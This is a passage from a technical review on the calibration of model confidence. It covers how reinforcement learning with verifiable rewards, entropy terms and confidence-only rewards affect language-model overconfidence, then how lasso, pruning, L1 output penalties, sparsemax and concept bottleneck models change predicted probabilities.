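The expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities, so an optimal model never gives a wrong answer to a question it can master. Ma and colleagues state in their main text that, without a term that rewards entropy, any optimal model puts all its probability on one correct solution. In their appendix, however, they prove only that every way of dividing the probability among correct solutions is equally good. An optimal model can therefore concentrate on one correct solution or spread its probability over several.

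However, the updates tend to concentrate probability on solutions that are already likely. Suppose a model writes correct solution A 40% of the time, correct solution B 10% of the time and wrong solutions the other 50%. If each solution had its own logit, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that logit would be the solution's probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. That gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for A and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for B, so training would raise A's logit four times as fast as B's, although both solutions earn the full reward.

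A penalty for moving away from the original model counteracts this. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight β, the best policy's probabilities are found by multiplying each solution's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the solution's reward, and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. Correct solutions therefore keep their original proportions to each other. Developers now often leave this penalty out, as both Ma and colleagues and Yaldiz and colleagues did.

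Putting all the probability on a correct answer is well calibrated, so the calibration errors come from questions the model gets wrong. If none of the model's sampled solutions to a training question is correct, GRPO has no signal to lower its confidence in the wrong answer. For new questions, Ma and colleagues point out that a small change in the input changes the model's logits only slightly but can change which answer is correct. If one number in a maths problem is changed, the model may remain almost certain of the old answer even though it is now wrong. This is a reason to expect confident errors on questions similar to the training questions, but it does not show how common they are.

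### Confidence before and after RLVR

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on maths problems. They tracked its confidence on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard questions from an American school competition. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally confident in all its answers.

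It is unclear how the paper calculated confidence. It defines confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, but a 500-token solution would then need an average token probability of 0.9997 to reach 0.88. The figures look more like per-token averages, and there is no reason to expect those to match accuracy.

The calibration errors in the paper are also hard to reconcile with these means. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. After GRPO, the model answered 42.5% of the AIME 2024 questions correctly, so a mean confidence of 0.98 implies an ECE of at least 0.55, but the paper reports 0.370. The paper also defines a measure of overconfidence as the part of ECE that comes from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, so it cannot exceed ECE. Yet the reported average of this measure over five maths benchmarks rose from 0.312 to 0.362 with training,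 while the average ECE after training was 0.248.

The AUROC results are easier to interpret because they depend only on how confidence ranks the solutions. Averaged over the five benchmarks, AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for text probability and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so after training, stated confidence barely distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. These results support the claim that RLVR made the model more confident and its confidence less informative, but they do not establish how large the calibration error is.

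The overconfidence existed before RLVR. Before applying RLVR themselves, Ma and colleagues tested models on two other sets of competition questions, and every model had an ECE above 0.3. Yaldiz and colleagues found the same on multiple-choice questions and content moderation. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on the correct answers with log loss. The averages in the table cover three sizes of Qwen3 and four datasets, two of which the models had not trained on. The last column assumes overconfidence in every bin, an assumption more likely to hold for the original and GRPO models than for the SFT models.

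| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.1% | 18.2% | 98.3% |
| SFT | 83.2% | 6.3% | 89.5% |
| GRPO | 86.0% | 13.3% | 99.3% |
| GRPO with a calibration term | 86.3% | 8.5% | 94.8% |

GRPO had a lower ECE than the original model in all twelve comparisons, but only because it was right more often. Its implied confidence was slightly higher in eleven of the twelve. RLVR did not remove the overconfidence, but this result does not show that RLVR created it.

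The comparison with SFT also changes more than the training method, because the SFT models answered immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first. Reasoning changes what the probability of the answer token means. Yaldiz and colleagues tested this on questions where the model was nearly certain, by replacing its reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, and was again nearly certain. When it produces the answer token, the model seems to copy the conclusion of the reasoning instead of assessing it.

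They also sampled 64 solutions per question from the original models and found that the answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of them. They conclude that RLVR cannot improve calibration because there are no moderately confident solutions for it to reinforce. That may be true of these models, but producing such solutions would not be enough. The reward depends only on correctness, so it would favour moderately confident solutions only if they happened to be right more often.

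### Changing the entropy term

These before-and-after comparisons cannot isolate the effect of entropy, because training changes many other things too. Jin and colleagues came closer to a causal test by adding the model's entropy to the GRPO objective and varying its weight, α. A positive α rewards varied text, and a negative α rewards predictable text. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with α set to −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, then compared the average log probability per token for correct and incorrect solutions.

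Before training, correct solutions generally had higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Plain GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap. The negative weight strengthened both effects and the positive weights weakened them, so overconfidence fell with each increase in α.

Part of this result is true by construction. When a model samples from its own distribution, the average log probability of its tokens equals its average entropy with the sign reversed, so rewarding entropy directly lowers the quantity that Jin and colleagues used to measure confidence. The narrower gap between correct and incorrect solutions is better evidence, since lower entropy alone need not narrow it. Jin and colleagues measured the probability of the text rather than how often answers given with a certain confidence were correct. They claim only a "potential correlation" between miscalibration and the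 collapse of entropy.

The clipping rule in GRPO also affects how quickly entropy falls, because it limits increases in probability more for rare tokens than for common ones. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 20% to 28%, entropy increased instead of collapsing. More updates on the same batch of solutions made entropy fall faster under the usual limit, as did less varied training questions.

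The clipping limit is not a reliable safeguard, however. Ma and colleagues list the same 28% limit among their training settings, and their model's confidence still rose to 0.98. They used a different model and different questions, and no experiment so far has separated the effects of the two.

### Rewards for confidence alone

In 2025 several groups rewarded confidence instead of correctness, on the same reasoning as Tent, that confident answers are right more often. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced RENT, which uses GRPO but replaces the correctness reward with the negative of the average entropy of the model's token predictions.

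On AIME 2024, RENT raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 11.0% to 27.0%. Some of that gain came from putting answers in the format the checker requires. A reward for correct formatting alone raised accuracy to 15.6%, as did random rewards. Across six models and five benchmarks, RENT beat the formatting reward in 25 of 30 comparisons.

In most of these tests, the model trained on the same questions it was tested on, though without seeing the answers. RENT, like Tent, is meant to be used this way, but such tests do not show that the model reasons better in general. Only GSM8K, a set of school word problems, had separate training and test questions. On GSM8K, RENT beat the formatting reward for three of the six models and lost for the other three, and it won by more than a point only for Mistral-7B.

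Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that a model can be confidently wrong, that such errors could make RENT "fail catastrophically", and that using it without safeguards could be dangerous. They also call the models well calibrated overall because accuracy and confidence rose together during training. Both averages can rise while confidence stays far above accuracy, so this is not evidence of calibration. In their tests, the entropy of the final answer tokens predicted accuracy poorly, and the entropy of the last part of the whole response predicted it better. This fits Yaldiz and colleagues' finding that the answer token only copies the conclusion.

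Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tested three ways of lowering entropy without labels. EM-FT trains the model directly to lower the entropy of its own outputs, and EM-RL uses low entropy as the reward. EM-INF adjusts the logits during generation without changing the weights. They report that, with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, EM-RL matched or beat GRPO trained on 60,000 labelled examples.

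EM-INF resembles sampling at a low temperature, but it can also change the order of the less likely tokens, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated with the 2025 results). According to the survey, the main limitation of all three methods is that they depend on confidence that tracks correctness. They are less suitable when the original model lacks the reasoning skill the task needs.

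*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports improvements after as few as ten training steps, but also that lowering entropy beyond a certain point may harm reasoning. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) rewards answers that agree in meaning with many of the model's other answers. The method drops questions on which the model is very uncertain, to limit the damage from popular wrong answers, and questions on which it is already nearly certain, because training on them risks overconfidence.

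### Why confidence rewards eventually fail

He and colleagues explain the early gains and the later failures with one mechanism. In their main example, training rewards each solution whose answer matches the most common answer in its group. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight β, the best policy for that reward multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). This adds 1/β to the answer's logit, whereas the power transformation of finished forecasts multiplies the logit.

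Suppose a model answers 15 on 40% of its attempts, 12 on 35% and something else on the rest, and 12 is correct. With β = 1, the share of 15 rises to 64% after one full round, 83% after two and 93% after three. Real updates go only part of the way in each round, but He and colleagues prove that the share still approaches 100% as long as 15 stays the most common answer and every update increases its share. The calculation does not depend on which answer is correct, so if 12 had been the most common answer, the same process would have made the model right almost every time.

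In tests with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, rewarding the most common answer at first worked as well as rewarding the correct one, or better. Later, the model's answers kept becoming more consistent with each other while its accuracy fell. Nearly every combination of settings led to the same decline, and the most stable one delayed it only to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

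Different confidence rewards failed in different ways:

- Rewarding the most common answer led to a slow decline. So did self-certainty, a reward for token predictions that are far from uniform.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole text made answers too short. At 0.95 per token, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.60, but a hundred have only 0.006.
- Rewarding low average entropy made the model repeat itself. If a 100-token answer has an average entropy of 0.4, adding 300 tokens of perfectly predictable repetition lowers the average to 0.1.

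To see whether this training corrects errors, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward. In 22 cases it became more confident without switching between right and wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

Training on one problem can still help with another. After training on six problems where the most rewarded solution was usually wrong, the model began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. However, these were the same two problems on which direct training had helped, so they were favourable test cases.

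They also found that training on small sets of questions did not cause a collapse, even when all the model's initial answers were wrong. This may reconcile their results with RENT's gains, since Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on sets as small as the 30 AIME questions. Confidence rewards seem riskier when training is longer and uses more questions. Rewards from an outside check do not depend on the model's initial confidence in the same way. In a preliminary test, He and colleagues saw steady improvement when the model learned from verifying its own solutions.

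### Scoring the stated confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes one remedy, RLCR, which subtracts the Brier score of the model's stated confidence from the reward. Ma and colleagues applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B and measured an average ECE of 0.139 on the five maths benchmarks, compared with 0.372 for the stated confidence of the GRPO model. AUROC was 0.753 with RLCR and 0.532 with GRPO.

Whether RLCR lowers accuracy depends on the comparison. Its average accuracy was 56.5%, against 60.4% for GRPO, but GRPO's figure fell to 57.4% when the prompt also asked the model to state a confidence, as RLCR's prompt does. In that second comparison, RLCR was more accurate on three of the five benchmarks and less accurate only on the two AIME sets, which have 30 questions each. Other experiments give stronger evidence that RLCR lowers accuracy. It was less accurate than GRPO on all three programming benchmarks,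 and on all five maths benchmarks with both Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. All these runs come from researchers proposing a competing method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Ma and colleagues explain the worse calibration with a proof that, in an overconfident model, raising accuracy conflicts with reducing calibration error. The proof includes the effect of training on confidence but omits a term for higher accuracy, which also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose correct solutions have an average confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85. Moving a tenth of the total probability from wrong to correct solutions raises accuracy by 0.10 and average confidence by only 0.01, so overconfidence falls by 0.09. When the missing term is included and calibration error is measured by the squared or absolute gap, the two goals never conflict in the way the proof describes.

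A more likely problem is the size of the reward. Under RLCR, a correct solution with stated confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², a difference of 2c. On a hard question where the model has a 10% chance of being right and states 0.1, a correct solution therefore earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which partly restores this difference, but variation in stated confidence then adds noise to the signal about correctness. This explanation would fit the losses on the AIME questions, but nobody has tested it.

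### Separating the two objectives

Ma and colleagues propose DCPO, a method that separates the correctness signal from the confidence signal. The model writes its solution, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for the solution tokens depends only on whether the answer was correct, and the reward for the tokens after the marker depends only on how close the stated confidence came to a target. That target is the average of the solution's correctness (0 or 1) and the share of correct solutions in its group.

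Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. When both signals applied to all tokens, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This result supports separating the signals, independently of the proof. On the programming benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy (51.5% against 51.4%) and reduced average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

However, DCPO's confidence reward is not proper. It penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target, so the best report is the median of the possible targets, not their mean. Suppose 80% of a group's solutions are correct and the model cannot tell which. The target is 0.9 for a correct solution and 0.4 for a wrong one, so the model does best by stating 0.9 every time. If only 20% are correct, the best report is 0.1, so in both cases the objective pushes confidence closer to 0 or 1 than the group's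 accuracy.

Using the group's share alone as the target removes this distortion, but it gave a higher ECE of 0.209. This may be because the model can often distinguish its correct solutions from its incorrect ones (DCPO's AUROC on AIME 2024 was 0.914). The more information the model has about each solution, the more justified its confidence reports near 0 or 1 are. A Brier penalty applied only to the confidence tokens would keep the separation and make the reward proper.

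Yaldiz and colleagues apply a similar separation to the probability of the answer token, so the model doesn't have to state a number. Their version of GRPO, in the last row of the earlier table, trains the answer token with a separate log loss. This loss pushes the model toward full confidence when the answer is correct and toward equal probabilities for all the options when it is wrong. Average ECE fell from 13.3% to 8.5%, with no drop in average accuracy.

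The probability that minimizes this loss is also too high. When a question has two options and the chosen one has a chance q of being correct, the average target for that option is q + (1 − q)/2. The loss is therefore lowest when an answer that is right 80% of the time gets a probability of 0.9. On the two moderation datasets, where the models were right about 87% of the time, this bias alone would produce an ECE of about 6 points, and the measured average was about 9. Much of the remaining error may therefore come from the objective itself. Ordinary recalibration could remove that part, and Yaldiz and colleagues report that recalibrating after their training tended to give the best calibration overall.

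Recalibrating a model after plain GRPO seems less promising. Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict correctness from the GRPO model's token probabilities. The network's average ECE was 0.271, slightly worse than the 0.248 for the uncorrected text probabilities, and its AUROC was only 0.575.

### Does accuracy suffer?

Results differ on whether a less concentrated model must be less accurate. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy fell with RLCR but not with DCPO. In experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues, the calibration term lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 2.7 points for the 4B model and 1.4 points for the 8B model, but raised it by one to two points on OpenBookQA, which the models had not trained on.

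Jin and colleagues found that GRPO does not need to lower entropy to improve accuracy. They measured the model's entropy before training, then rewarded entropy whenever it fell below that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 continued to rise and ended higher than with plain GRPO, which levelled off early. During training on maths, entropy correlated strongly and negatively with accuracy on a programming benchmark (−0.89) but hardly at all with accuracy on AIME 2025 (0.05).

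Holding entropy at its original level also preserves the model's original calibration, good or bad. This helps little with the models that Yaldiz and colleagues tested, which already gave their answer tokens probabilities near 1 before any reinforcement learning. Such models need a training term that scores confidence against outcomes, and the results so far suggest that this term reduces accuracy least when it acts only on the tokens that express confidence.

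## Sparsity penalties on weights, outputs and concepts

A sparsity penalty pushes some of a model's numbers to zero during training. Developers use it to make a model smaller, or simple enough for a person to read. The usual one, the L1 penalty, adds λ times the sum of the numbers' absolute values to the training loss. Whether this sharpens the predicted probabilities depends on which numbers are penalized. Setting weights to zero in a regression model moves its predictions toward the base rate, whereas an output of zero is an extreme probability.

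### The lasso and the calibration slope

The lasso is regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients, which are the weights of the input features. Ridge regression penalises their squares instead. The L1 penalty pushes every coefficient toward zero with the same strength, however small the coefficient is, so weak ones reach exactly zero and drop out of the model. The ridge penalty pushes less as a coefficient shrinks, so ridge regression keeps all of them in the model.

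In the simplest case, linear regression with uncorrelated standardised features, the lasso subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each coefficient. If that amount is 0.2, coefficients of 1.0 and 0.3 become 0.8 and 0.1. The lasso doesn't normally penalise the intercept, so as the penalty grows, every prediction moves toward the average outcome. This counteracts the overconfidence that Bai and colleagues found in ordinary logistic regression, where noise makes the fitted weights too large.

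Medical statisticians check the result with the calibration slope, a version of the test that David Cox used on forecasts in 1958. They fit a logistic regression of new patients' outcomes on the predicted logits. The slope and offset of this regression are the *a* and *b* of Platt scaling. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. With a slope of 0.8 and no offset, patients given a 90% risk have the event 85% of the time, and those given 10% have it 15% of the time. Predictions can all be too high or all too low even when the slope is 1, so statisticians also check the average prediction.

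In *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning*, Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024) simulated 1,000 datasets in which only five of the 12 features affected the outcome. They called a model well calibrated if its calibration slope on new data was between 0.9 and 1.1. Within that range, a stated risk of 90% can correspond to a true rate of about 88% to 92%. With 900 patients, the sample size that published guidelines recommend for this problem, unpenalised logistic regression was well calibrated in only 46% of the datasets.

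The lasso and ridge brought the slope closer to 1 on average, but they often shrank the coefficients too much, especially in small samples. The slope also varied more from dataset to dataset than without a penalty. Pavlou and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how software chooses λ. Ten-fold cross-validation fits the model on 90% of the patients and tests it on the rest. Smaller samples need more shrinkage, so the λ that works best for 810 patients is too large for the final model, which uses all 900.

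They correct this by drawing 1,000 patients with replacement from the original 900, so that each cross-validation fit uses 900, and repeating this 100 times. With λ chosen this way, about 65% of lasso and ridge models were well calibrated, about the same as for models that multiplied all the unpenalised coefficients by one estimated factor. With 680 patients, 53% of models were well calibrated with the correction and 35% without a penalty.

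Even the corrected methods do not always help. With 680 patients, the corrected lasso had a slope closer to 1 than unpenalised regression in 71% of datasets. By chance, some unpenalised models already have a slope of 1 or more, and shrinking them makes their predictions too moderate. The lasso improved the ranking of patients more often, in 94% of datasets. Pavlou and colleagues also tested ridge on records of 16,679 heart valve operations. The corrected version had better slopes but the standard version had a marginally better Brier score, so calibration and the Brier score again favoured different models.

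The methods are least reliable when there is little data. In *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) simulated datasets of 100 to 1,000 patients with 20 features, 15 of which were noise. In the smallest samples, some methods gave calibration slopes from about 0 to 5. A slope of 0 means that patients with high and low predictions have the event equally often. With a slope of 5 and no offset, patients given a 60% risk have the event 88% of the time. In the larger samples, slopes mostly fell between about 0.8 and 1.2, and the choice of method made little difference.

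A small sample contains too little information to show how much shrinkage a model fitted to it needs. Riley and colleagues showed this with a linear model that predicted blood pressure a year ahead. With 262 patients, they estimated that the coefficients should be multiplied by 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With 50 patients, the estimate was 0.78, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.21. Both intervals include values below and above 1, so neither sample was enough to determine whether the predictions should be made less or more extreme.

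A single λ large enough to suppress the noise features also shrinks the features that matter. van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025), in *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, note that ridge can therefore be more accurate than a model with little or no shrinkage but worse calibrated. They recommend separate penalties for groups of features, or a Bayesian model with a separate penalty for each coefficient, which shrinks strong features less. In their logistic regression simulations, separate penalties could improve calibration compared with a single one.

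### Pruned neural networks

Pruning removes connections from a neural network by setting their weights to zero, which saves memory and computation. Most methods remove the smallest weights and then continue training the network. The remaining weights can grow during this training, so pruning, unlike the lasso, does not necessarily reduce the logits. Its effect on calibration is therefore hard to predict, and some published studies report better calibration after pruning while others report worse.

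*Calibrating the Rigged Lottery* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2023) concluded that sparse training worsens overconfidence. The paper studied RigL, a method that keeps the network sparse throughout training and, at regular intervals, replaces the smallest weights with new connections where the gradient suggests they would reduce the loss most. On CIFAR-100, a 50-layer ResNet with 95% of its weights removed was more overconfident than the full network.

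In *Sparse Deep Learning*, Sun, Xiong and Liang (2021) concluded that removing weights is useful for improving calibration. Their method trains a full network, gradually introduces a prior that draws most weights toward zero, removes the weights that end up below a threshold, and retrains the rest. They compared it with the full network and with DPF, an existing pruning method.

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, also found better calibration after pruning. They trained an 18-layer ResNet to predict 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as "smiling" or "blond", from celebrity photographs, and gradually removed the smallest weights during training.

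The table shows how the results change as the share of removed weights increases. All rows except the last are for CIFAR-10.

| Network and method | Weights removed | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, RigL (Lei and colleagues) | 80%, 99% | 4.2%, 5.7% | 94.0%, 91.3% |
| Wide-ResNet-22-2, RigL (Lei and colleagues) | 80%, 99% | 3.2%, 1.5% | 93.1%, 83.8% |
| ResNet-20, DPF (Sun and colleagues) | 0%, 80%, 90% | 2.6%, 3.9%, 2.9% | 92.9%, 92.2%, 90.9% |
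| ResNet-20, prior-based method (Sun and colleagues) | 0%, 80%, 90% | 2.6%, 2.3%, 1.8% | 92.9%, 92.3%, 91.3% |
| ResNet-18, celebrity photographs (Iofinova and colleagues) | 0%, 99.5% | 5.4%, 1.3% | 90.4%, 91.1% |

The two RigL rows come from the same experiment but show opposite trends. If both networks were overconfident in every bin, then between 80% and 99% sparsity the ResNet-50's average confidence fell by about 1 point while its accuracy fell by almost 3, and the Wide-ResNet's confidence fell by about 11 points while its accuracy fell by 9. The Wide-ResNet is much smaller, and with 1% of its weights left it probably could no longer fit the training images closely enough to predict their labels with high confidence.

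Network size may explain part of the wider disagreement. On CIFAR-100, Lei and colleagues found that the ResNet-50's ECE rose as they removed up to about 95% of the weights, then fell, then rose again when the network became too sparse to learn much. In a smaller network, ECE should start to fall at a lower sparsity. That would fit the results for the Wide-ResNet and for DPF, whose ECE was higher than the full network's at 80% sparsity and then started to fall. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested a range of network sizes with the same pruning method.

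It also doesn't explain two rows, in which calibration improved without an initial rise. In the celebrity experiment, the pruned network was slightly more accurate than the full one, which suggests that pruning reduced overfitting. Unlike the other methods, Sun and colleagues' method uses a prior to pull weights toward zero before removing them, which makes it more like the lasso. They also report an even lower ECE, 1.1% at 90% sparsity, for a version that averages 75 networks. Averaging itself softens predictions, so that figure can't be attributed to pruning alone.

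Lei and colleagues propose a repair that temporarily switches off randomly chosen remaining weights during training and, toward the end, averages the weights from several stages into one network. This cut the ResNet-50's ECE at 99% sparsity from 5.7% to 3.0% and raised its accuracy by about a point. A well-known alternative, averaging predictions over random deactivations at test time, had a lower ECE in five of the eight settings they tested, but it was less accurate, and on the Wide-ResNet at 99% sparsity it raised ECE to 15%.

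### Better calibrated but less informative

Pruning can lower ECE without making the probabilities more useful. Every pruned network in Sun and colleagues' calibration tests had a higher log loss than the full network. When their method removed 90% of the ResNet-20's weights, ECE fell from 2.6% to 1.8% while log loss rose from 0.228 to 0.262. Log loss probably rose because the network lost resolution, meaning that it became worse at telling the classes apart, even though its confidence was closer to its accuracy.

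On the celebrity photographs, the share of predictions between 0.1 and 0.9 was roughly twice as high at 99.5% sparsity as in the full network. Iofinova and colleagues also counted how often each network predicted the rarer value of an attribute, using a cut-off of 0.5. The full network predicted it 90% as often as it occurred, and the sparsest network 81% as often.

This is compatible with better calibration. Suppose ten photographs each have a 30% chance of showing a moustache. A calibrated network gives each one a probability of 0.3. These probabilities add up to three, the expected number of moustaches, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the network predicts none. The error comes from the cut-off. Iofinova and colleagues found that choosing a separate cut-off for each attribute also reduced the networks' tendency to exaggerate associations between attributes and groups such as men.

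The increase in uncertainty depended on the training set-up. When Iofinova and colleagues trained a separate network for each attribute, the unpruned networks' predictions were already quite uncertain, and pruning hardly changed that.

Recalibrating a pruned network can correct its confidence but cannot recover distinctions the network no longer makes. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (Shihab, Habib and Mondal, 2026) argues this for temperature scaling. Suppose a network gives husky photographs the logits (3, 1, 0) for husky, wolf and cat, and gives wolf photographs (1, 3, 0). If pruning changes both to (2, 2, 0), husky and wolf have equal probabilities at every temperature. A suitable temperature could make the probabilities match how often each animal appears in these photographs, but the network still couldn't tell huskies from wolves.

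Shihab and colleagues measure the loss with conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels instead of a single label. They score each label by the negative logarithm of its probability. Using held-out examples, they find the cut-off that 90% of the correct labels score below. For a new text, they output every label that scores below this cut-off. If the held-out examples resemble the new ones and were not used in the pruning, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even for a very poor model, though its sets will be larger.

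The test used RoBERTa, an older language model, to sort texts into 14 topics. Both the full model and a version with half its weights removed by size reached 90% coverage, but the full model needed an average of 1.43 labels per text and the pruned model needed 2.31. The correction therefore restored the guarantee, but the pruned model's answers were less specific.

Their remedy is to estimate how much removing each weight would change the correct label's score, and to keep the weights whose removal would change it most. This reduced the average set to 1.88 labels. In a Qwen model with half its weights removed, it cut the average set from 10.1 labels to 8.6, but the model still classified only 37% of the texts correctly. Other pruning methods that use gradients from labelled data did almost as well. In one comparison, the average set had 9.2 labels with such a method and 9.0 with the simplest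 form of the new one. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and the existing method was more accurate.

These experiments support the claim that pruning removes information, but they do not directly test temperature scaling. A direct test would fit a temperature to a pruned network and measure how much of the increase in log loss remained. Sun and colleagues' figures suggest that much of it would remain, because their pruned ResNet-20 had little overconfidence left to correct.

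### An L1 penalty on the outputs

An L1 penalty on a softmax output has no effect. The probabilities are never negative and sum to 1, so the sum of their absolute values is always 1 and the penalty has no gradient. A penalty on the logits pulls them toward zero, which makes the probabilities more equal rather than sparser.

The penalty does change probabilities that need not sum to 1. A network that tags photographs, for example, may use a separate sigmoid for each tag, since a photograph can show both a beach and a dog. For a tag with true probability q, log loss with an L1 penalty has the expected value

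J(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p) + λp.

Its derivative is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)) + λ. Setting this to zero gives

q = p + λp(1 − p),

so the best report is always below the true probability unless the event is impossible or certain. With λ = 0.5 and p = 0.2, the formula gives q = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.28. The network therefore reports 20% for a tag that applies to 28% of such photographs.

| True probability | Best report, λ = 0.5 | Best report, λ = 1 | Best report, λ = 2 |
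|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| 0.28 | 0.200 | 0.151 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.382 | 0.293 | 0.191 |
| 0.8 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.347 |
| 0.95 | 0.908 | 0.776 | 0.454 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |

An entropy penalty moves a probability toward the nearer of 0 and 1, but the L1 penalty always moves it toward 0, which makes low probabilities more extreme and high ones less extreme. When λ is above 1, the highest possible reported probability is 1/λ, even for an event that is certain.

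The L1 penalty can also change the predicted class. With λ = 0.5, the report passes 0.5 only when the true probability passes 0.625, so the network predicts "no" for events that are somewhat more likely than not. With this penalty, the spam filter from the first section would report 0.8 for an email whose true spam probability is 0.88. It would therefore keep emails with a true spam probability between 0.8 and 0.88, although deleting them has the lower expected loss.

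As with an entropy penalty, anyone who knows λ can recover q from the formula. Temperature scaling alone would recover it poorly, because the penalty mostly shifts the logits instead of stretching them. At λ = 0.5, it lowers the logit by about 0.41 for very rare events and by about 0.69 for nearly certain ones. Platt scaling could remove most of this shift with its offset b. Again, a real network with shared weights may not reach the probabilities the formula gives.

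### Outputs that reach exactly 0 and 1

Sparsity can also come from the function that turns logits into probabilities. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, often gives probabilities of exactly zero, which softmax never does. It outputs the probability distribution closest to the logits in Euclidean distance. *Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors* (Campos, Cálem and colleagues, 2025) describes sparsemax as a member of the entmax family, in which a parameter γ controls how readily zeros appear. Softmax has γ = 1, sparsemax has γ = 2, and every value above 1 can produce zeros.

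With two classes, sparsemax gives the first class a probability of (1 + d)/2, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, where d is the first class's logit minus the second's.

| Difference between logits | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1 |

Softmax turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the first section into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while sparsemax turns them into 1, 0 and 0. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 changes the sparsemax output to 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Sparsemax can give a probability of exactly 1 at a temperature of 1, whereas softmax only approaches that probability as the temperature approaches zero.

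Log loss does not work with such outputs. If an event happens after the model gave it a probability of exactly 0, the loss is infinite, and one such case makes the average infinite. Training cannot easily correct the error, because a small change in the logits leaves the probability at 0.

Developers therefore train these models with Fenchel–Young losses, a different family that Campos and colleagues describe as a generalisation of log loss. When both probabilities are above 0, the two-class sparsemax loss equals (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct class, so it is the Brier score of that forecast. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0, the loss is the size of the difference between the logits. For example, a wrong answer with a difference of 3 gives a loss of 3, which is large but finite.

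So within this range the loss is proper, and the exact zeros and ones do not come from a biased objective like the L1 penalty on sigmoid outputs. With finite data, however, a flexible network can still bring its training loss to zero by separating the logits by at least 1 on every training example. It may then assign a probability of exactly 1 to its predictions on similar new cases, including some that it misclassifies.

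Logit differences of 1.1 and 6 both become a probability of 1, so recalibrating the output cannot separate them. If the developers stored the logits, they can still apply a temperature or fit a new map.

Campos and colleagues use the zeros to build prediction sets. They include every label with a probability above zero and choose the temperature so that the set contains the correct label in, for example, 90% of cases. This guarantees the sets' coverage but does not calibrate the probabilities inside them. The correct label may have a probability of exactly 0 in up to a tenth of cases, so the model is expected to have an infinite log loss even when it works as intended.

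### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes its predictions in two steps so that people can follow them. It first predicts named concepts from the input, such as "red breast" or "hooked beak" for a photograph of a bird. A second part of the model then predicts the species from those concepts alone. A person can inspect the concepts, correct one that is wrong and see how the prediction changes.

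A lasso penalty on the second part of such a model makes each species depend on only a few concepts. An L1 penalty on the concept probabilities makes the model list fewer concepts per photograph, but biases the probabilities downward according to the formula above. Developers can also replace each concept probability with 0 or 1, which makes the concept "hard" instead of "soft".

Researchers use hard concepts to avoid leakage. A soft concept can take many values, so it can carry information about the final label that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose stripes are equally common in two species. A network trained on both steps at once could output 0.90 for striped birds of one species and 0.95 for striped birds of the other. Rounding would give the right answer about stripes every time, but the second part of the model could also use the difference to identify the species, which would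 make the explanation "it has stripes" false.

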